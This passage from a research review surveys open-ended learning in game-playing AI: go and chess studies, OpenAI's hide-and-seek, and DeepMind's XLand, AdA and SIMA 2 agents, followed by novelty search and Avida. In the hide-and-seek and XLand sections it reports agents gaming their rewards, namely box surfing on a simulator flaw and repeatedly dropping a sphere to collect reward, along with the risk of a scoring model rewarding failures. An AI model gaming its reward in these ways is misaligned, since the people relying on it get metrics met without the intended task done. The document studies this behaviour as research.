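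The effect on opening strategy was smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. When he mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, he found that the AI era had slightly extended existing groups of openings and created no new ones. Young professionals changed openings much more in the early 1930s.

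The first two moves are a coarse measure, since eight combinations account for 90 per cent of the games. A player can also open traditionally and do something new at move 10. Shin and colleagues would count that as novelty, but it would not change Beheim's measure of the first two moves. Together, the two studies suggest that professionals mostly used what they learned to find better continuations of openings they already knew.

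### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Historical records cannot show which particular ideas passed from a program to a person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract individual ideas and teach them. AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, without human games. To choose a move, it searches through possible continuations and selects the most promising. The researchers compared the activity inside its network along the line of play it preferred, $z_t^{+}$, with the activity along a line it rejected, $z_t^{-}$. They then looked for a vector $v$ that satisfied

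$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, and kept $v$ as simple as possible by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Such a vector may represent something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. With the inequality reversed, it may represent something that the plan avoids.

To find the useful vectors, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted each vector and checked whether it improved on other positions that fitted the same one. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, so people might already know the ideas they represented.

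In the next stage, four of the world's best grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
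| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues consider the combination of such ideas in these positions new, though they cannot show that AlphaZero learned the parts separately and then joined them.

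The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied equally odd puzzles unrelated to the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but doubt that such experienced players would be easily influenced in this way. The scores could also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that grandmasters in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. With four players and about a hundred answers, the experiment shows that such teaching may be possible but provides little evidence of how well it works.

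### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

The rules of a board game list every legal move, but a physical setting allows many more actions, including some that its designers have not thought of. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues studied competition in a simulated physical setting in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents could see other agents and objects only if they were in front of them with nothing in the way. Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96 steps, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earned any reward during that period.

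After that, at each step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents that strayed too far outside the play area received −10. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

| Stage | Total games (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them. |
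| 2. Shelters | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them. |
| 3. Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. |
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. |
| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. |
| 6. Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build. |

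The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The others come from Baker and colleagues, who report that the first shelters appeared after about 25 million games, ramp use after another 75 million, and ramp defence after 10 million more.

The order of the stages shows how an autocurriculum works. Each strategy became useful only because the other team had learned the one before it. A ramp is useless to a seeker when the hiders stand in the open, so seekers had no reason to learn about ramps until the hiders built shelters. Locking a ramp wastes a hider's time unless seekers use ramps.

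The hiders on a team also learned to divide the work, often by each fetching a separate box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

These results depended on the designers' choices. When they varied the arena less from game to game, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes only ran away with a box as a shield. Agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 segments of experience, instead of the usual 64,000, never reached ramp defence. Baker and colleagues also tried replacing the hide-and-seek reward with one for reaching situations the agents had rarely encountered. A single agent moved boxes a great deal when the researchers judged rarity by the boxes' positions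 alone, but boxes moved far less in runs with one to three agents where they judged it by everything the agents could observe. Competition led to shelters without the researchers having to choose which observations mattered.

### Box surfing as strategy and as loophole

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts. They had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to deprive the seekers of their only tool. Box surfing surprised them, and OpenAI wrote in its account of the project that the team did not know the environment supported some of the strategies.

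Surfing works because the simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are not touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can grab it and push itself along, and the box moves with it. In reality, a person who stands on a box and pulls at it gets nowhere, because the pull on the box and the push of the person's feet cancel out.

Baker and colleagues present surfing as the fifth stage of emerging strategy, but near the end of the paper they also list it among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment. The same list includes hiders leaving the arena behind a shield of boxes. Both descriptions of surfing are fair, because the project had two purposes. The researchers wanted to know whether competition would keep producing new strategies, and surfing is good evidence that it did. They also hoped agents would learn skills relevant to the physical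 world, and for that purpose surfing is a loophole. It would pass the test of emergence based on surprise, since that test does not depend on whether a behaviour is useful.

The progression also ended after six stages. Baker and colleagues think agents in this environment are unlikely to get further, so they don't expect it to keep producing new behaviour indefinitely.

### Inventing a strategy and using it elsewhere

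Baker and colleagues tested whether agents that had built millions of shelters in hide-and-seek had learned a general skill of moving boxes to where they are needed. They used five new tasks in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of object and the same actions. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations and agents that started from random weights. For four of the tasks, they trained all three kinds of agent on the task itself. For the fifth, a counting task, they froze the policy network and trained only a small added part that read its memory.

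| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of training in hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it, and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both alternatives |
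| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than agents trained to seek unfamiliar situations |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as starting from random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

The task in the last row relied on the skill the hiders had most obviously practised, building shelters, but their experience gave them no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder instead of themselves. OpenAI similarly reports that the agents could move objects precisely within the game but could not use this ability in another setting with only a little training.

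Baker and colleagues suggest that the gains on three tasks came from reusing *features*, and that better results on the other two would have required reusing *skills*. A feature here is a useful way of representing what the agent observes, such as where it has been or which boxes it has locked. A skill is a way of acting, such as placing a box against a wall. The network may have learned to place boxes only as part of a whole hiding routine, and not as a separate skill with its own start and stop (an "option", in the options framework) that it could reuse in another task.

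They offer this as a conjecture, and one of their additional tests gives it some support. Among agents taken from successive stages of hide-and-seek, later ones did better on the tasks that relied on memory and navigation, but performance on the building tasks did not depend on how far the agents had progressed. The differences between the kinds of agent were small, and most comparisons used only three training runs, so the ranking on any single task is weak evidence.

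Inventing a strategy within a game is therefore a separate achievement from applying it to a different task, and the evidence for invention is much stronger. The board games fit this pattern too. Backgammon players switched from slotting to splitting because of a program, but they were still applying its idea to backgammon. The weaker version of AlphaZero that learned from selected positions got better at chess, and nobody tested it on anything else.

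Some outside experts had doubts of this kind about hide-and-seek from the start. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer results suggest that this experiment mostly fitted agents to a niche. Its agents had played only one game, so perhaps nothing in their training favoured skills that worked outside it. Baker and colleagues expected more general skills from environments where agents have to use each skill in many contexts. DeepMind later tested this idea in XLand by training agents on a wide range of games and holding others back.

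## Training on many tasks and testing on tasks left out

When an agent trains on many tasks, the algorithm tries to raise its average return over all of them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_m p_m\, J_m(\pi)$$

Here $p_m$ is task $m$'s share of the training, and $J_m(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on that task. Suppose there are a million tasks, all equally common. A trick that adds 100 points on one of them raises the average by 0.0001. A habit that adds one point on a tenth of them, such as turning around to look for the object in the goal, raises it by 0.1, a thousand times as much. Broad training therefore favours habits over tricks, and a habit may also work on a *held-out task*, one that the designers use only for testing.

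Training on many tasks works only if the agent earns at least some reward on many of them. Designers therefore need a large supply of tasks and a way to pick the ones that suit the agent at each stage of training.

### Goals made from simple statements

DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, to provide many tasks for training and others to leave out for testing. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Two or three players move around on floors of different heights, usually connected by ramps. They can carry cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that are black, purple or yellow. Every player also has a gadget. One type freezes an object in place for five seconds, and another removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds.

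The designers did not write a separate reward for each game. They wrote a small language of *predicates*, statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "I hold the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". The relations are "near", "on", "see" and "hold", and the word "not" can reverse any of them. Predicates joined by AND form an option, and options joined by OR form a goal. The reward for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

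$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum works as AND and the maximum as OR.

For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow sphere, or to see an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere. An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one gets $\min(1,0) = 0$ for the first option. If an empty-handed opponent then comes into view, the second option gives $\min(1,1) = 1$, so the agent earns 1 for each step while this remains true. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible return is 900.

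With about 200 predicates, and goals made up of three options, each with three predicates, the language can express more than $10^{18}$ goals and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. These include familiar games such as hide-and-seek, in which one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. In the test version of Capture the Flag, each player's goal is to have both the purple cube and the black cube on their own floor.

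The agent receives a camera image, a signal for whether it is holding something, and its own goal. It does not observe the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to recognise from the image whether it has succeeded.

### Tasks that keep pace with the agent

Most tasks drawn at random from such a large space are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. The training system therefore tries out each new task before using it. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a player that acts at random. The thresholds vary, but Stooke and colleagues give some examples: the agent should never score more than 450, it should beat the random player by more than 2 points every time, and the random player should average less than 5. With these thresholds, four invented tasks would fare as follows:

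| Random player's returns | Agent's returns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | All 0 | Reject, because the task is too hard |
| 0 to 1 | 20 to 200 | Train on it |
| 0 to 1 | 300 to 700 | Reject, because the task is too easy |
| About 20 | 100 to 300 | Reject, because reward comes without skill |

A task that is too hard to pass the filter in the agent's first week may pass later. The designers also trained several agents at the same time, each with its own thresholds. From time to time, they replaced a worse agent with a copy of a better one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. As training went on, the accepted tasks came to involve stronger opponents, more competition and fewer options, although nobody had specified these changes. This is an autocurriculum, as in self-play, but both the filter and the opponents shape it. In one comparison, choosing tasks without the filter cut performance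 on the harder test tasks by about 65 per cent.

This process ran for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the one before, and it also played against that agent. In the first two generations, the designers replaced the ordinary reward with

$$r'_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

which pays the agent whenever its goal changes from false to true or back again. The agent earns a point for reaching the goal, another for undoing it, and so on. An agent with the ordinary reward has a reason to leave things alone, since it might already be in a rewarded state without knowing it. The substitute encouraged it to handle objects and find out what it could change. From the third generation on, the agents trained with the ordinary reward.

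| Result on held-out tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score that the agent reached or exceeded on 90% of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The scores compare each agent with the best mixture of agents that DeepMind had already trained for the same goal, so they can exceed 100 per cent. They do not measure how close an agent came to perfect play.

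### Games the agents had never practised

The main test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven different sets of partners or opponents, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of these tasks. This shows wide coverage but not mastery, because one rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count. According to Stooke and colleagues, the remaining 5 per cent were impossible even for people, such as making an unwilling opponent pick something up.

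The designers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. On these, the final agent averaged 585 points, which is at least 65 per cent of what a perfect player could get. In Capture the Flag, the fourth-generation agent could find the opponent's cube but often lost its way back. The fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube home, although it had never practised the game.

In one test task, the agent earned reward whenever a purple sphere was neither on the floor at the bottom of a slope nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent exploited a loophole by repeatedly lifting the sphere and dropping it, which earned reward during each brief fall. Its successor threw the sphere up the slope and stopped it from rolling back down, often by pinning it against a wall for the rest of the game. Neither agent had trained on this task, so the improvement came from further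 training on other tasks.

Stooke and colleagues describe three habits in detail:

- *Switching between options.* An agent had picked up a black pyramid and was looking for a way to the orange floor, where it could earn reward by putting the pyramid down. A yellow sphere came into view, and putting the pyramid near that sphere was another rewarded option. The agent changed course and took the pyramid to the sphere.
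- *Experimenting.* An agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, pausing to look at them. When it came upon an arrangement that satisfied the goal, it stopped moving them.
- *Simple tool use.* An agent had to get near a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. It threw objects about until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, froze the slab in place, and walked up it.

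The designers had built part of the first habit into the network, which estimates the value of each option separately and can switch to whichever looks best. Evidence for the second habit comes not only from the agent's movements but also from the activity inside the network. Stooke and colleagues could use that activity to tell whether the agent was in a rewarded state with at least 80 per cent accuracy, even though the agent never received the reward as an input.

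The third habit is the most interesting because the program that generated the training worlds never produced an upper floor with no way up. Like the tray that the delivery robot wedged under a door, the slab served a purpose it had not served in training, though luck played a large part in where the slab landed. Stooke and colleagues think the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may move objects around when it has no better option. They present only one episode of each habit, which doesn't show how often it works.

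The failures suggest that it often doesn't. The agents never managed tasks that needed several ramps. When a chasm separated them from an object, they fell in and could not get out. Training had never included a pit without an exit, so they had no reason to learn caution. They also failed to lead a following player onto a particular floor, which would have required experimenting with that player's behaviour instead of with cubes.

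### A head start on further training

Broad training can also make new tasks easier to learn. Stooke and colleagues gave the final agent 100 million more steps of practice (about 30 minutes) on each of the hand-written tasks they selected. They gave an untrained agent the same amount of practice.

| Agent | Average return as a share of 900 |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent after 100 million steps on the task | 9% |
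| XLand agent with no practice on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million steps on the task | 77% |

The untrained agent usually earned no reward. The XLand agent even learned an easier version of the task of leading a follower, on which it had scored nothing before. The comparison does not count the billions of steps in the original training, so it shows an advantage only for someone who already has the trained agent or can use it on enough tasks to justify that training.

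These gains are much larger than the slight ones that OpenAI's agents got from playing hide-and-seek. The difference fits Baker and colleagues' idea that practice in many settings makes skills more general. But the comparison is not a clean test, because XLand's new tasks used the same goal language as its training tasks, while OpenAI's agents moved from hide-and-seek to tasks with quite different rewards.

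### Adapting within a few attempts

In some tasks, an agent can't know the answer in advance. If a hidden rule determines which two objects combine into a third, even a perfect player has to try some combinations first. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports the results for DeepMind's next agent, AdA, which had to experiment in this way.

The designers extended XLand with *production rules*. When a rule's condition is met, for example when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, the objects involved disappear and others may take their place. The agent can read some rules, but others are partly or completely hidden. In one test, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys objects the agent needs.

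AdA makes several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory between them. Its weights stay fixed throughout the test, as in *RL²*, but its network is much larger and its training tasks are far more varied. AdA also receives its previous reward as an input, which the first XLand agents did not.

In the test with the black cube, AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts and sometimes reached the dead end. Once it had found the solution, it gathered the right objects more directly. It improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of 1,000 computer-generated held-out tasks. Although it had trained with one to six attempts per task, it still benefited from having 8 or 13.

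The AdA study compared two pools of training tasks, one with 200 million and one with 25 billion. Networks of the same size did better on held-out tasks after training with the larger pool, and a larger network gained more. This supports the value of variety more directly than the comparison with hide-and-seek, because the type of task stayed the same. A method that favoured tasks with a high estimated *regret* (the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own) clearly beat choosing tasks at random. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, found that when a task includes an opponent, the highest-regret world and the highest-regret opponent, each considered separately, may not form the highest-regret pair. His method therefore keeps a separate collection of worlds for each opponent.

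### The comparison with human players

To compare how quickly AdA and humans adapt, the designers recruited 100 people to play 30 held-out tasks written by hand. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of XLand. Because people remember tasks they have already played, each person played a given task under only one limit, which was 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 attempts. This produced about 19 results for each combination of task and limit.

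The median scores of both AdA and the people rose with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did. This is evidence that AdA can learn some unfamiliar tasks within minutes, as people do. It is weaker evidence about who plays better, because people reported lag that may have lowered their scores, and because the designers scaled the scores on each task by the return of a version of AdA trained on that task.

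AdA never trained on the 30 hand-written tasks, but its designers used performance on them to choose the training settings for their best agent. Those settings may suit the 30 tasks better than other tasks, so the 1,000 generated tasks are a more reliable measure of AdA's performance within XLand.

AdA solved one task that people failed, which probably required very precise control. People solved another that AdA could not, in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move a second. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly any training that could have taught it to use tools, whereas people had used them all their lives. AdA's speed at test time also depended on 100 billion steps of training, which would take a person more than a century to play.

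Over a few attempts, two copies of an agent trained on cooperative tasks learned to divide the work, for instance by passing objects over a wall. They shared a reward for succeeding together, but it did not specify who should do what.

### Unfamiliar games and generated worlds

Both XLand agents could accept only goals expressed in the language their designers had created for them. SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, takes instructions in ordinary words and plays video games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), its designers started with a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model for language and images. They trained it on recordings of people playing, paired with instructions, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check for success.

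The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games. The designers tested SIMA 2 in several games and worlds that they had left out:

| Test | What was unfamiliar | What may have helped |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | Its graphics, menus and mechanics | Gathering, crafting, building and combat in the training games |
| Minecraft, 50 tasks with 15 starting situations each | Playing the game | Text and pictures about Minecraft in Gemini's training |
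| The Gunk, a story-driven game | Its dark look and its plot | Practice at navigating and using tools |
| Worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that turns text or an image into a playable scene | Realistic scenes made for the test | Gemini's general knowledge, and the same controls |

ASKA only became available to the public in June 2024, so Gemini had less chance to learn about it than about Minecraft. The designers scored the agent numerically in ASKA and Minecraft, and judged its behaviour by observation in The Gunk and the Genie worlds. They report that SIMA 2 can complete non-trivial tasks in unfamiliar games and even in realistic scenes.

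One of the main numerical claims about SIMA 2 is that it roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to human performance. This result comes from the games it was trained on. The tests started from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the maps and menus were familiar. Some time limits were as short as three seconds, and the human players did better without time limits. SIMA 2 remained further behind people at gathering resources and combat.

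Gemini, the language model in SIMA 2, lets the agent follow kinds of instructions that its gameplay data did not include. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent worked out that this meant the red one. It also followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although it had learned to act only from English ones, and it took an axe emoji and a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. In each case, Gemini's knowledge made the agent more useful by connecting an unfamiliar instruction to a skill it already had, such as chopping down a tree.

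Google DeepMind (2025) reports that SIMA 2, after starting from human demonstrations, can also learn new games entirely through self-directed play, and that the experience it gathers can train the next version. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent tries them, and another model scores the attempts. The designers have tried this in Genie worlds as well. This comes closer to open-ended learning than XLand did, because people do not have to write the tasks or the rewards. It also creates a new source of loopholes, because if the scoring model scores a failed attempt as a success, training will strengthen the failure. The designers collected human ratings to calibrate such scoring models, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

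The company also acknowledges that SIMA 2 still has trouble with tasks that take long-term planning or many steps, and that its memory is short, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*.

### Robots with unfamiliar objects and tasks

Many recent robot models are *vision-language-action models*, which are trained first on images and text and then to produce movements. Examples include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence. According to *SIMA 2*, such models can handle unfamiliar objects and scenes, but they learn mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than from their own experience.

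A robot that has learned to put cups in a sink may also manage with a cup of another shape or in another kitchen, but it is still doing the same task. Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested longer combinations of known skills, such as *RoboHiMan* and *Decompose and Reorganize*, had more mixed results. In *Decompose and Reorganize*, the successful system's developers tested it themselves. Their result is good evidence that the system can combine skills, but not that it can handle whatever a stranger might ask.

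The same reservation applies to XLand, AdA and SIMA 2, since in each case DeepMind trained the agent, chose the tests and reported the results. The Minecraft tasks came from MineDojo, an existing set of tests, and ASKA is a commercial game, so DeepMind had less control over those than over XLand, but it still chose which tasks to include. In an independent test, outsiders would choose the tasks after training had finished.

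### Degrees of novelty

"Held out" can describe anything from a rearranged room to a job on which nobody has ever trained a machine. The results are easier to compare when sorted by what was new:

| What is new | Results | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | New XLand worlds; new starting positions in SIMA 2's training games | Goals, objects and controls |
| The goal, in the same language | Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek in XLand; AdA's tasks with new combinations of hidden rules | Relations, objects and types of rule |
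| The kind of goal | Nothing from XLand or AdA; no clear case from SIMA 2 | Objects and controls |
| The physical setting | SIMA 2 in ASKA, Minecraft and Genie worlds; robots in unfamiliar rooms | Keyboard and mouse, or the robot's body, and familiar kinds of task |

The upper floor without a ramp belongs in the first row, but it is more demanding than the other cases there because the world generator could not have produced it. This case also shows that the rows are not ordered by difficulty, as does AdA, which solved tasks with new hidden rules but failed when an ordinary-looking task required a tool.

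Stooke and colleagues offer a way to measure novelty within the second row. They define the distance between two goals as the share of all combinations of true and false predicates in which only one of the goals gives a reward. Two predicates, A and B, have four combinations. The goal "A" gives a reward in two of them and "A and B" in one of those two, so the goals differ in one combination out of four and the distance is 0.25. The distance between "A" and "not A" is 1, the largest possible.

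The measure helped the designers keep games very similar to the test games out of the validation tasks. However, it counts differences in reward, not in behaviour. Replacing "near the sphere" with "near the pyramid" can change the reward in half of all cases, even though an agent that can find one object can probably find the other. Capture the Flag, which people recognise as a game with its own strategy, is presented to the agent as a goal made up of two statements about cubes on a floor.

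This kind of distance doesn't apply to the goals in the third row, because they can't be expressed in the language. XLand's reward depends only on the current state, so "visit the orange floor and then the blue one" can't be a goal. A designer could build a world that forces the agent to act in a certain order, as AdA's rules do, but couldn't make the order itself the goal. SIMA 2 can receive such an instruction, but it is hard to establish whether this would be a new kind of goal, since its designers would have to search both the gameplay recordings and everything Gemini learned from.

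The XLand agents succeeded at tasks that their designers had specified. The designers wrote the language for describing goals, used it to define Capture the Flag, and gave the agent that goal at test time, but they did not specify how to play. Doncieux and colleagues defined open-ended learning as learning in which the designer knows neither the task nor its domain, and XLand's designers knew both. SIMA 2 comes closer to this definition in ASKA, a game whose makers had no part in the agent's training, though SIMA 2's designers knew the game when they chose it as a test.

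The designers had foreseen some of these behaviours. Their hand-written tests included one named "Tool Use", so they had at least considered that an agent might use objects as tools. But they may not have expected an agent to throw a slab and freeze it where it landed.

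## Old solutions that solve problems they were not made for

The designers of XLand filtered practice tasks by the scores the agent was already getting. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists who work on evolutionary search, argue that scores can be a poor guide to what a system should keep. They think a system often reaches a hard result through *stepping stones*, solutions to one problem that later make a different problem solvable. A stepping stone may score badly on the problem it later helps to solve.

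### The stepping-stone argument

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, made the case for evolutionary algorithms. Step by step, it runs:

1. A search guided by an objective keeps the candidates that score closest to the goal and discards the rest.
2. The intermediate results that lead to a hard goal often do not resemble it, so they score badly.
3. People cannot say in advance which intermediate results those are, and this gets harder as the goal becomes more ambitious.
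4. Therefore a search guided by the objective tends to discard what it needs, and people cannot fix this by rewarding the right intermediate results.
5. A search that keeps whatever differs from its earlier finds will keep some of the useful results, even though nobody knows which ones they are.

Lehman and Stanley call an objective *deceptive* if it points the search in the wrong direction. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you try to pull your fingers out. Anyone who measures progress by how far apart their fingers are will stay stuck, because the way out begins with pushing them together.

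The argument doesn't apply where the objective is a good guide, as many are. Its last step is the most doubtful, because there may be so many behaviours to find that collecting them is no better than trying everything. Lehman and Stanley answer that a robot's body and surroundings limit what it can do. A huge number of neural networks will drive a robot into the same corner, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. They also use an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to appear first. Once a two-legged robot has tried the simple ways of falling over, it has to stay up for a moment to do anything new.

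In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman later took the argument well beyond computing, insisting that people can give up a fixed objective without wandering aimlessly. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley asked whether merely setting an objective in advance does hidden harm. They asked this partly because of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures without a set target.

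### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley tested the argument on a simulated robot that had to get through a maze in a fixed time. Six sensors measured its distance to the walls, and four showed the direction of the goal. NEAT evolved the network that steered the robot. In the hard maze, some dead ends came close to the goal, and the route there first led through places much further away.

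One version of the search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. The other version, *novelty search*, scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had finished:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual at the time. The distance is squared. With $k = 2$, a robot that stops 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2.5, and one that stops 10 and 12 units away scores 122. The goal's position doesn't affect the score. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

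| What the search selected for | Medium maze: runs that succeeded | Hard maze: runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The paper later reports 4 successes instead of 3 for the goal-directed search, but the difference is unimportant. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. A general lack of variety doesn't explain the failure, since NEAT protects unusual networks from competition whatever it selects for. Both methods always succeeded in the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the goal-directed search.

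Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be misleading, so it shows only that deception can happen. Their second experiment is more persuasive because they did not design it to deceive. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance. The best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance reward. Lehman and Stanley warn that novelty search is not simply better. It does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an objective for that stage.

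### Logic functions built from simpler ones

In digital evolution, researchers can record every ancestor of a successful program and check what that program was built from. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves.

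A program gained extra processing time if it performed a logic function on 32-bit strings. The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which outputs 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 elsewhere, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 elsewhere. EQU takes at least five NANDs, more than any other function of one or two inputs. Performing a function that takes at least $n$ NANDs multiplied a program's supply of processing time by $2^n$, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32.

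The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they went through more different programs than those in the first row, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million.

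For the middle row, the researchers withdrew the reward for each simpler function and each pair of them in turn, which made 36 versions. They ran ten populations of each version, and EQU evolved at least once in every version. A population evidently needed some simpler functions to build on but could do without any one or two of them. Since there was no single right set of stepping stones, this is good evidence for the claim that nobody can name the right ones beforehand.

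In one population that the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared after 111 steps of genetic change, 18 of them harmful at the time. The step just before EQU left the program unable to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had this defect. But when the researchers reversed that change in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost its ability to perform EQU. EQU depended on 35 of this program's instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions.

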